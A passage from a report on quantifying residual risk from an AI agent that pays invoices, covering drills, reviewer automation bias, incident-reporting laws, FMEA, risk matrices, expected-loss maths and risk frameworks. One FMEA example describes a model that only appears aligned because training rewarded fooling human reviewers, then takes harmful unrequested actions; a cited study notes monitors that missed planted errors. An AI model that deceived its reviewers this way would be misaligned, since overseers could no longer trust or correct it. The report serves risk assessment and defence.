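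A few drills can reveal a missing password or an outdated telephone number, but they provide little evidence about rare delays. If ten drills all finish within 24 hours, the upper bound on the share of incidents that would take longer is still 26%, by the same calculation as for a clean test record. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 successful drills. Staff who know a drill is coming may also respond faster than they would to a real alert.

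A rollback needs its own trial because the earlier prompt may not work with a supplier file that has since changed, or the provider may have withdrawn the earlier model. In the trial, the company switches some traffic to the earlier version, times how long it takes for every payment to go through that version, and checks that the payments are correct. If the company's rollback took 24 hours, as OpenAI's did, it would use up the whole recall period, so the company would have to cut the agent's access to the bank first.

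A person who approves payments before they are sent is also a safeguard, and the company has to measure how well that person works under normal conditions. If one clerk has to approve all 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, the clerk has about 14 seconds for each. If a proper check takes a minute, the work needs more than four clerks. A trial in which the clerk has an hour to study 20 payments would therefore overstate the clerk's sensitivity in normal use.

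The share of wrong payments in the trial also matters, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wrong payments are rarer still, at one in 1,000. But if the company plants errors at that rate, the clerk has to review 50,000 payments to see 50 errors, which takes 25 days. The company can compromise by planting errors at a somewhat higher rate over several weeks and treating the result as probably too favourable.

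People also tend to agree with a computer's suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of those ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

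That experiment used medical images, and the effect may be larger or smaller for invoices. The company can measure the effect by giving clerks the same kinds of error with and without the agent's proposed payment on the screen. If they catch 90% without the proposal and 60% with it, they should probably enter the amount and account number themselves before they see the agent's version. This takes longer, so it may be practical only for large payments.

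The clerks' rate of agreement with the agent is as poor a measure as a monitor's accuracy, because a clerk who approved every payment without reading it would score 100%. The company should instead report the clerks' sensitivity, their false-alarm rate and the number of payments they reviewed per hour.

### Why mean time to repair misleads

Many organisations summarise their response in one number, the mean time to repair (MTTR). Repair is the wrong end point for estimating harm, because the harm stops at containment, which may come days earlier. Other organisations use MTTR to mean the mean time to respond, recover or resolve, so two companies' figures may not measure the same thing.

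Even a mean time to containment would be misleading, because most incidents are short and a few are very long. Suppose the company contains nine incidents in one hour each and a tenth in 91 hours. The mean is ten hours, but no incident took close to ten hours. If the company then cuts the nine short incidents to 30 minutes each, the mean falls only to 9.55 hours.

Chance can change the mean much more than that. Suppose each incident has a 10% chance of being long, and the company has ten incidents a year.

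| Long incidents in the year | Probability | Mean time to containment | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| One | 39% | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Two or more | 26% | 19 hours or more | Nearly always 1 hour |

The mean could fall from 19 hours to one hour between two years even if the response had not improved. The median is much steadier, but it does not reflect how long the longest incidents last, and those may account for most of the loss.

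It is more useful to report the number of incidents, the median, the longest time and the share contained within the company's budget. For the ten incidents above, that would be "median one hour, longest 91 hours, nine of ten contained within 24 hours of the start". The last figure requires the company to add the detection time to each response time. With only ten incidents, the upper bound on the share that miss the budget is 39%. The figures should also include incidents that are still open, which the Kaplan–Meier method can handle in the same way as failures not yet detected.

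### Legal deadlines for reporting

Several laws set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious AI incidents.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days in general, 10 days after a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, but see below |
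| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU deadlines come from the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*. They are upper limits, because a provider must report as soon as it establishes that a link between its system and the incident is at least reasonably likely. The 15-day period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

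According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the amended Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 73 is not among the exceptions. But the Article 73 duty to report concerns only high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections that classify and regulate those systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The duty to report therefore probably has little practical effect until those dates.

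Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign the EU's code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

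Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the date California's law starts to apply, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives its deadlines. CIO Dive reports that developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the law's sponsor adds that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so they can't wait until they are certain.

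These laws probably don't require the invoice company to report, because it does not develop frontier models and paying invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Even if they did, meeting their deadlines would not show that the company had contained an incident quickly. If the faulty update costs $1 million a day, the company could leave the agent running, lose $3 million before a 72-hour deadline or $15 million before a 15-day one, and still report on time. The deadlines also exclude detection time, because they are counted from when someone becomes aware of the incident.

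The rules allow for ongoing incidents. Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report and requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action after reporting. The code of practice also provides for updates every four weeks, which would be unnecessary if developers had always resolved their incidents before reporting. New York's reporting form, as IRMI describes it, must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it is not required to ask about containment. The EU code asks for more, including a timeline, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause.

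Outsiders may not be able to check the reports either. Incident reports under the California law are exempt from the state's public records act, according to Counsel Stack, which reproduces the law on its website. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, since people who fear a fine are less willing to describe what went wrong. A company that wants to improve its response therefore needs its own record of each stage, separate from what it sends to a regulator.

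Reporting rules can also limit how a company responds. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Revoking the agent's access to the bank stops the payments without altering the model, prompt or logs. An engineer who rewrites the prompt to see whether the errors go away may destroy the evidence, so the company should save a copy of the whole configuration first.

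## Combining the estimates into one statement of residual risk

The finance director now has separate estimates of how often the agent fails, what a failure costs, and how long the company takes to detect and stop one. The director needs to combine them before acting on them. Many organisations rate each quantity on a short scale and multiply the ratings. This method is quick, but it can rank a small risk above a large one, and nobody can compare the result with the price of a safeguard. Expressing the risk in money takes longer but avoids both problems. The invoice figures are fictional, as before.

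### Scoring failures from 1 to 10

The best-known scoring method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) traces it from the US Army in 1949 through the Apollo programme to the car industry, where Ford was the first to use it.

A team goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step, and lists the ways each could fail, with causes and effects. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the training that should align a model with human wishes. The failure is that the model only appears aligned, the cause is that the training rewarded outputs that fooled human reviewers, and the effect is that the model later takes harmful actions nobody asked for.

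The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often the cause arises) and for detection, where 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the ratings gives a score from 1 to 1,000:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
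| The agent sends a very large payment to the wrong account | The company loses $200,000 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The agent puts the wrong reference on a payment | A clerk spends a few minutes matching it, at a cost of $2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

By this score, the company should fix the references first, even though misdirected large payments may have a higher expected loss. Suppose an occurrence rating of 2 means one failure per million payments and a 5 means 1,000 per million, and the checks miss 10% of failures with a detection rating of 2 and 50% of those with a 5. The expected loss per million payments is then 1 × 10% × $200,000 = $20,000 from misdirected large payments and 1,000 × 50% × $2 = $1,000 from wrong references.

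The ratings are only ranks, and here a severity of 10 is 100,000 times as bad as a severity of 2, not five times. Wheeler (2011) points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that multiplication makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. He also found that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, and that as many as 24 combinations share one score. For example, a dangerous car fault that occurs without warning and a flaw in fit and finish can both score 360. Each affects about one car in three, and they score the same because the factory has a fair chance of catching the dangerous fault at the design stage and no chance of catching the cosmetic one.

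Wheeler suggests rating each quantity from 1 to 5 and writing the digits side by side, with severity first. A failure rated 5, 1 and 1 becomes 511 and ranks above one rated 2, 3 and 3, which becomes 233. This keeps severe failures at the top, but it also ranks a severe failure that almost never happens above a slightly less severe one that happens daily.

In 2019, the American and German car industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority number with a rating called Action Priority, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced the rating. A lookup table assigns each of the 1,000 combinations of scores a high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must either improve its controls or document why the existing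 ones are adequate.

*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes two failures that the table separates correctly. Ratings of 10, 6 and 2 and ratings of 2, 6 and 10 both give a risk priority number of 120, but the life-threatening failure gets a high priority and the barely noticeable one a low priority. The table gives both invoice failures a low priority, which may be reasonable for the large payments if the existing checks already catch most errors. As Barsalou explains, Action Priority ranks the need for action and not the level of risk, so the finance director can't use it to find out how much risk remains.

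FMEA is still useful for making a team think through each part of a system, and its ratings can help sort a long list. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) used an adapted version to sort alerts from an experimental AI system for auditing accounts. In 220 runs on made-up documents, fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 lesser ones to automatic tracking, so people had to read only about 2% of the findings. But a severity rating cannot help with a failure that no monitor reports, and the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

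### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a rating, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of a likelihood band and a severity band. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

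Suppose the invoice company considers errors frequent if there are more than ten a year and severe if they cost more than $10,000 each. It rates a risk as high if the errors are both frequent and severe, medium if they are only one of the two, and low if they are neither.

| Error | Times a year | Loss each time | Annual loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment to a supplier that has closed | 9 | $9,000 | $81,000 | Low |
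| Small overpayment | 11 | $100 | $1,100 | Medium |

The error with the lower rating costs 74 times as much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this kind of reversal "risk inversion" and illustrates it with Cox's example of two fuel-leak hazards under a US military standard.

Narrower bands would fix this example but create new boundaries elsewhere. Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Wrong payments follow that pattern, with many small losses and a few very large ones. Two people can also put the same risk in different cells, because each has to choose a single severity band for a harm that might cost $100 or $200,000. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind each rating.

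### NVIDIA's score

At least one AI company uses a formula much like the risk priority number. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability.

Likelihood runs from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of a rating for how long the hazard lasts and one for how suddenly it starts. Observability is the sum of a rating for how hard the hazard is to detect and one for how unpredictable it is. Each of these four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2.

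The formula has no term for the amount of harm. A $10 payment and a $200,000 payment both get the maximum severity of 4 if they go instantly and permanently to the wrong account. If both errors are random and hard to detect, observability is 3. A very common $10 error then scores 4 × 4 × 3 = 48, and a very rare $200,000 error scores 1 × 4 × 3 = 12.

NVIDIA considers the stakes in a separate preliminary rating based on a product's use, capabilities and autonomy, so a model for healthcare gets more scrutiny than one for retail. Simkin and colleagues also say they care more about the relative level of risk across products than the exact size of any single risk. But a score that omits the amount of harm can get the relative level wrong too.

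The framework includes a template for recording residual risk. In its example, a model that could spread disinformation starts with a score of 49. Blocking toxic prompts reduces the likelihood, rate limits slow the onset, and watermarks make the output easier to detect. Together, these measures bring the score down to 5. No combination of NVIDIA's ratings multiplies to 49, so the example probably just illustrates the format. Even with valid scores, a fall from 48 to 5 would not mean that expected harm had dropped by 90%.

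### The loss in money

The expected-loss equation avoids these problems because its inputs are probabilities and dollars. For the invoice agent, it helps to separate the errors that occur every day from sudden faults that raise the error rate until somebody stops them.

The agent passed 3,000 tests without an error, so it could still be making up to two wrong payments a day, each costing $500 on average. The 5% audit catches 4% of them on the same day, in time for the bank to recall the money, and the company loses the other 96%:

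2 × $500 × 0.96 = $960 a day, or about $350,000 a year.

Two a day is the upper bound, so the true figure may be much lower. The calculation excludes the automated monitor because the company has not yet tested it with planted errors.

In Srivastava's general formula, the loss with a check in place is the loss without it multiplied by (1 − d × t × c), where d is the probability of detecting a failure, t is the probability of acting in time once it is detected, and c is the probability that the action then contains it. For the audit, d is 0.04, and t and c are both 1. A monitor that detects every failure but always alerts staff too late has a t of zero, so it does not reduce the loss. The formula assumes that the failures a check catches would have caused as much loss as those it misses. If the clerks mostly catch trivial errors, the formula understates the remaining loss.

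Suppose a fault raises the number of wrong payments to 20 a day, at a cost of $10,000 a day. The audit takes 1.25 days on average to catch the first wrong payment, the company stops the agent half a day later, and the bank recalls all payments from the last day before the stop. With these averages, the company loses the money from 1.25 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.75 days, or $7,500.

That is too low, because a fast detection cannot offset a slow one. If the audit finds the fault within an hour, the company recovers everything, but it doesn't make a profit that would balance a fault lasting four days. The company starts to lose money only if detection takes more than half a day, and the chance of that is e^(−0.5 ÷ 1.25), or 67%. In those cases the average further wait is still 1.25 days, since an audit that has found nothing so far is no closer to finding something. So

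average loss per fault = 0.67 × 1.25 days × $10,000 a day ≈ $8,400.

About one fault in 20 costs more than $32,000. Four faults a year add about $34,000 to the expected loss.

The same formula shows how much each improvement would save. Doubling the share of payments audited to 10% halves the average detection time and cuts the loss per fault to about $2,800. Halving the response time to a quarter of a day cuts the loss only to about $6,900.

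| Change | Ordinary errors, per year | Four sudden faults, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350,000 | $34,000 | $384,000 |
| Audit doubled | $336,000 | $11,000 | $347,000 |
| Response time halved | $350,000 | $27,000 | $378,000 |
| Usual error rate halved | $175,000 | $34,000 | $209,000 |

The cost of sudden faults depends largely on detection and response. The cost of ordinary errors depends on the usual error rate, so stopping the agent sooner doesn't reduce it, and a larger audit barely does because it still misses 92% of those errors. If faults happened once a week instead of four times a year, they would cost about $436,000 a year, more than ordinary errors.

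The last row of the table requires a better agent. Another 3,000 clean tests would also halve the upper bound, and with it the $350,000, but they would only give the company more information about its actual losses without changing them.

The $8,400 estimate is also based on the company treating every error the audit catches as a possible fault and stopping the agent. At the usual error rate, this causes a false alarm every 12.5 days. If the company instead waits for enough evidence to limit false alarms to one a year, detection takes four days on average and each fault costs at least $35,000.

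### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a check on account numbers misses 10% of wrong payments and a clerk misses 20%. Multiplying these rates to estimate that 2% get past both is valid only if their misses are independent.

Out of 1,000 wrong payments, the account check misses 100 and the clerk misses 200. If the clerk catches all of the 100, nothing gets past both. If all of the 100 are among the clerk's 200, then 100 get past both, five times as many as multiplication predicts. The failure rates alone show only that the share is somewhere between 0 and 10%. For failure probabilities a and b, the limits are

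the larger of 0 and (a + b − 1) ≤ probability that both fail ≤ the smaller of a and b.

Srivastava uses this range unless someone has shown that the safeguards are independent. A third check that misses 30% of wrong payments would leave the upper limit at 10%, because it might miss every payment that the other two both miss. When the dependence between safeguards is unknown, the worst case is therefore the miss rate of the best single safeguard.

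Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that multiplying the separate reliabilities of agents built on the same model is invalid, because AI systems often share errors. Safeguards can also share data, software, passwords or a supplier.

The range is sometimes narrow enough to use as it is. Suppose the company finds in testing that the monitor and the clerk who reads its alerts together miss 55% of ordinary errors. The audit misses 96%, so between 51% and 55% get past both checks. The annual loss from ordinary errors falls from $350,000 to between $186,000 and $201,000, and the company should report the higher figure.

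When the range is too wide, the company can test the safeguards together by planting wrong payments, sending each one through both checks, and counting how many get past both. If none of 299 planted payments gets through, the upper bound is just under 1%, and the company doesn't need to assume independence. The planted errors have to include the kinds that both checks might miss, such as payments that match a false entry in the supplier file.

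### Carrying the uncertainty through

The $384,000 total combines an upper bound for the error rate with single best guesses for everything else, so it is hard to say how cautious it is. Setting every input to its upper limit is more cautious but may be far too pessimistic. A simulation instead tries many combinations of plausible values. For the invoice agent, each run has four steps:

1. Draw an error rate from those still plausible after 3,000 clean tests, assuming that every rate was equally plausible beforehand.
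2. Draw an average loss per wrong payment between $250 and $1,000, with values below $500 as likely as values above it.
3. Draw a number of sudden faults per year between two and eight, with values below four as likely as values above it.
4. Calculate the expected annual loss from these values, using the same average loss for ordinary errors and faults.

After many thousands of runs, the results give a range for the expected annual loss.

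| Result | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| Average of all runs | $166,000 |
| 95th percentile, if the three inputs are independent | $460,000 |
| 95th percentile, if the three inputs rise and fall together | $770,000 |
| Every input at its upper limit | $835,000 |

About 8% of the runs with independent inputs exceed $384,000, so that total is fairly cautious but not a worst case. The difference between $460,000 and $770,000 comes entirely from the assumption about dependence. The inputs might well rise together, for instance if a new group of suppliers sends invoices that are both larger and more confusing. If the company doesn't know whether they do, it should report both figures.

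In the last row, if each of the three upper limits holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. The company can therefore claim only 85% confidence that all three hold, even though the combined figure is usually much too high.

As with the ransomware estimates, a single year could be much worse than this range suggests. One misdirected payment of $200,000 would exceed the average of all the runs.

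Comparing two options by subtracting their ranges of losses can also mislead. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented agent that handles 100,000 sessions and, without monitoring, loses between 1,000 and 12,000 units of currency. Monitoring would prevent between 25% and 58% of that loss, leaving between 424 and 8,976. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that monitoring could reduce losses by as much as 11,576 or increase them by as much as 7,976.

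The second possibility makes no sense, since monitoring here can only reduce the loss. It arises because the subtraction compares a low loss without monitoring to a high loss with monitoring, although both depend on the same unknown failure rate. Applying the percentages to the same starting loss gives a saving between 252 and 6,912. In a simulation, the company can avoid this mistake by calculating the loss with and without monitoring in each run and recording the difference.

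### FRIESA-K

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, combine the estimates in another way. Their model, FRIESA-K, follows a failure along a path through the system, for example from a corrupted sensor reading to a collision. The risk for each path is

risk = frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification ÷ K.

Reachability is how exposed the path is, exploitability is how feasible the failure or attack is, and amplification is how far the damage spreads. K measures how well the safeguards work. Many scoring methods would ask an expert to rate that, but Karim and colleagues calculate it from a simulation in which the system moves between six states: safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. Each move has a rate, so faster detection means a higher rate of moving from compromised to detected.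 A system that reaches the catastrophic state stays there. K compares how often that happens by a deadline:

K = probability of catastrophe without the safeguards ÷ probability with them.

A K of 1 means that the safeguards make no difference, and a K of 2 means that they halve the probability of catastrophe.

In one of the two worked examples, a warehouse robot has to stop before it hits something. With the safeguards, the probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 0.506 and K is 1.527, so without them the probability would be about 0.77. The robot still has a roughly even chance of catastrophe once the failure has begun, and readers couldn't tell this from the improvement alone. In the other example, a bank's agent processes loan documents, and the safeguards reduce the probability from about 0.30 to 0.223, for a K of 1.339.

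| Example | Residual-risk score | Average of 5,000 simulated runs | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | 2,563,283 | 2,553,038 | 6,766,279 |
| Bank agent | 966,412 | 954,231 | 2,348,066 |

Karim and colleagues state that these scores are only for comparison and are not in units of money or physical loss. Under the chosen inputs, the robot's path is riskier than the bank agent's, but the scores don't establish whether either risk is acceptable. The inputs are values assigned by experts, not measurements. The model also treats the factors above the line as independent, and Karim and colleagues list correlation between them as future work.

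The comparisons between safeguards are more useful. Weakening detection or response raised the robot's score the most, while the bank agent's score depended mainly on detection. The model adds a separate penalty for time a system spends degraded while nobody can observe it. This penalty hardly matters over 0.75 seconds but can dominate the score over a 12-hour hospital shift.

K leaves out the size of the loss, as a simple version for the invoice agent shows. Let catastrophe mean that a sudden fault costs the company at least one payment it can't recall. Without the audit this is almost certain, and with it the probability is 67%, so K is about 1.5. Doubling the audit lowers the probability to 45% and raises K to about 2.2. The risk measured by K falls by a third, but the average loss per fault falls by two thirds, from $8,400 to $2,800. This is because K depends only on whether the company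 misses the deadline, while faster detection also reduces how much it loses when it does. The state model therefore fits the robot, where a collision either happens or doesn't, better than it fits losses that grow by the day.

### A model statement for the invoice agent

A statement of residual risk has to show what the estimate covers and what nobody has been able to estimate. For his hypothetical refund agent, Srivastava records an upper bound of 6% on the chance that a forced attempt at an excessive refund succeeds. He gives no figure for harm caused by the refund policy itself, because nobody has collected data on it. He lists insurance against fraud as a transfer of risk, since it changes who pays for the harm without preventing it.

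The invoice company's statement could follow the same pattern.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System covered | Version 14 of the agent, with its prompt, supplier file, payment tool, payment limit and account check, paying 2,000 invoices a day for one year |
| Ordinary errors | No wrong payments in 3,000 tests on randomly drawn invoices. At 95% confidence, the agent makes no more than two a day. At $500 each, they cost up to $350,000 a year after recalls. |
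| Sudden faults | About four a year, each causing 20 wrong payments a day and costing $8,400 on average, for a total of $34,000 a year. One in 20 costs more than $32,000. |
| Expected annual loss | $384,000 with the error rate at its upper bound. In simulation, the average is $166,000 and the 95th percentile is $460,000, or $770,000 if the error rate, the loss per error and the number of faults rise together. |
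| Severe case | $1 million, if a faulty update misdirects a full day's payments and the bank recovers none of them |
| Safeguards counted | A daily audit of 5% of payments, which caught 40 of 50 planted errors. Staff stop the agent within half a day of any caught error, and the bank recalls payments less than a day old. |
| Safeguards not counted | The automated monitor, which the company has not tested with planted errors. Insurance, which would pay for some losses but prevent none. |
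| Harm not expressed in money | Suppliers may wait for money after a wrong payment. The company has not estimated how many would be unable to pay their own staff. |
| No reliable estimate | Fraud, because nobody has attacked this version of the agent. Disclosure of suppliers' bank details, because the tests did not look for it. Neither is in the totals, and neither is zero. |
| Assumptions most likely to fail | The mix of invoices stays the same, the bank continues to recall payments for a full day, and faults are no more frequent than last year |

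## What published risk frameworks require and what they leave out

Most published frameworks would help the finance director's company name its risks, assign people to manage them and keep records. None would specify how many wrong payments are too many, and few would help the director estimate how many there are.

The table compares the main published risk frameworks. Nearly all of them call for some monitoring and an incident plan, so a "yes" under detection time or response time means that the framework also requires its users to measure how long detection or response takes.

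| Framework | Likelihood | Severity | Detection time | Response time | Method | Limit on residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, among its safety metrics | No | Each organisation sets its own |
| NIST generative AI profile | Yes | Yes | No | As in the main framework | A list of risks and suggested actions | Each organisation sets its own |
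| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Each organisation sets its own |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Yes, as guidance | Yes, as guidance | No | No | A general process | Each organisation sets its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | "Acceptable", with no level given |
| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | Yes | Yes | No | No | A detailed process | The manufacturer sets it in advance |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Yes | Yes | Partly, through "controllability" | Partly, through "controllability" | A detailed process | The developer sets it in advance |
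| Frontier AI companies' own frameworks | Rarely | Sometimes | No, though some set intervals between evaluations | No | Capability thresholds tied to safeguards | No company combines probability with severity |

A company that wants a certificate to show its customers would choose ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's framework is free and covers many of the same topics. The two sector standards are more useful for making the estimates, even for a company that makes neither medical devices nor cars. Whichever framework or standard it chooses, the invoice company still needs its own time budget, such as the 24 hours in which its bank can recall a payment.

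### The general frameworks from NIST and ISO

In its framework, NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance but expects it to follow its sector's rules on tolerance where these exist. NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in areas where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. Under the framework, if a risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage it.

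NIST gives several reasons for the lack of numbers. Experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and results from a laboratory may differ from results in use. The developer of a model may also use different measures from the company that deploys it, or keep its measures private. For example, a model's provider might report the rate of harmful answers per conversation, while the invoice company needs the rate of wrong payments per invoice. NIST adds that a risk that cannot be measured is not necessarily high or low. NIST is revising the framework.

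NIST's 2024 generative AI profile applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks that these systems create or make worse, including confabulation (false statements presented with confidence) and weaknesses in information security, and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. The profile is a useful checklist for finding scenarios, but the invoice company could carry out every relevant action and still not know how often its agent pays the wrong account.

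ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and records. According to Schellman, which assesses companies against the standard, an organisation must estimate the likelihood and impact of its AI risks, including the impact on individuals and society, and compare the results with its risk criteria. The organisation chooses those criteria, so two certified companies could tolerate very different error rates, such as one wrong payment a year and ten a day. To compare the companies' reliability, a customer also needs their criteria and test results.

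ISO/IEC 23894 gives detailed guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk, and lists sources of risk particular to AI. It sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. The general frameworks overlap, so work on one helps with another. NIST has matched the parts of its framework to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can often use the same risk assessment for both.

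### The EU AI Act's test of acceptability

Unlike the NIST and ISO frameworks, Article 9 of the AI Act is law. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must estimate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and keep reviewing them as data come in after the system is on the market. They should first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then control what they can't remove, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the people who deploy the system.

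After these steps, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify what level is acceptable or who judges it, so the provider initially has to decide. It does require testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is the closest it comes to requiring a number.

The provider chooses the threshold, but the article doesn't specify which statistic to compare with it. Suppose a provider sets a maximum failure rate of 0.05% and its system passes all 3,000 tests. The observed failure rate of 0% meets the threshold, but the 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% does not. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor could use an upper limit out of caution or a lower one to avoid regulation. For the threshold to give a definite result, the provider should also specify the statistic and the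 confidence level.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft European standard, sent to the standards bodies' members for comment in May 2026. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It also does not cover risks to organisations themselves. The standard might therefore eventually help the maker of a recruitment system assess harm to job applicants, but it would not help the invoice company assess its own losses.

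Legal scholars have tried to define "acceptable" more precisely. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and supported amendments that would add reasonableness, cost–benefit considerations and guidance from regulators. The final article partly does this by covering only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider could use these arguments to justify its decision that a residual risk is acceptable, but a regulator might not accept them.

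The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it starts with the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products such as medical devices and lifts. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed them because standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The new dates apply even if the standards are unfinished.

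High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that a private employer starts using in November 2027 might therefore be exempt from Article 9 for years. If the tool is built on a language model, its exemption may depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

The start date for monitoring and incident reporting duties is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products, two years before the rules that classify those products as high-risk apply. Makers of these products should get legal advice before assuming they have until 2028.

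### What carries over from medical devices and cars

Medical device makers have been estimating residual risk for much longer, and ISO 14971 gives them a fuller procedure. The manufacturer first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. It then lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm from each, adds controls and estimates again. It has to check whether the controls create new hazards, and it may weigh a residual risk that fails its criteria against the medical benefit. Finally, it evaluates all the residual risks together. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information that could change the estimates.

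The standard's explanatory material splits the probability of harm into two parts:

probability of harm = probability of a hazardous situation × probability that it leads to harm.

At the invoice agent's usual error rate, the first part is the 0.1% chance of a wrong payment. The second is the 96% chance that the audit doesn't catch a wrong payment in time. Multiplying them gives a 0.096% chance of a loss per payment. The calculation has no separate term for detection, but a better audit lowers the second part. If nobody can estimate the probability, the manufacturer has to evaluate the risk from its possible consequences. A company could evaluate the risk of fraud against its agent the same way until somebody has tested for it.

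Most of the ISO 14971 procedure works for language models. Setting the criteria for acceptable risk before testing is especially useful because it stops a company from choosing a limit that its results already meet. But the standard is written for devices with a stated medical purpose and a design that the manufacturer controls. A company that uses a hosted model doesn't control its training or updates, and staff may use a general-purpose assistant for work that nobody has assessed. Comparing risks with benefits is also harder, because a patient usually bears a device's risk and receives its benefit, whereas a supplier may go unpaid because of an agent that saves somebody else money.

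ISO 21448 is more relevant to language models because it covers vehicle functions that can cause harm without a fault. A camera-based braking system might miss a pedestrian in low sun even though every part works as designed. Similarly, a language model can misread an invoice even though no component has broken.

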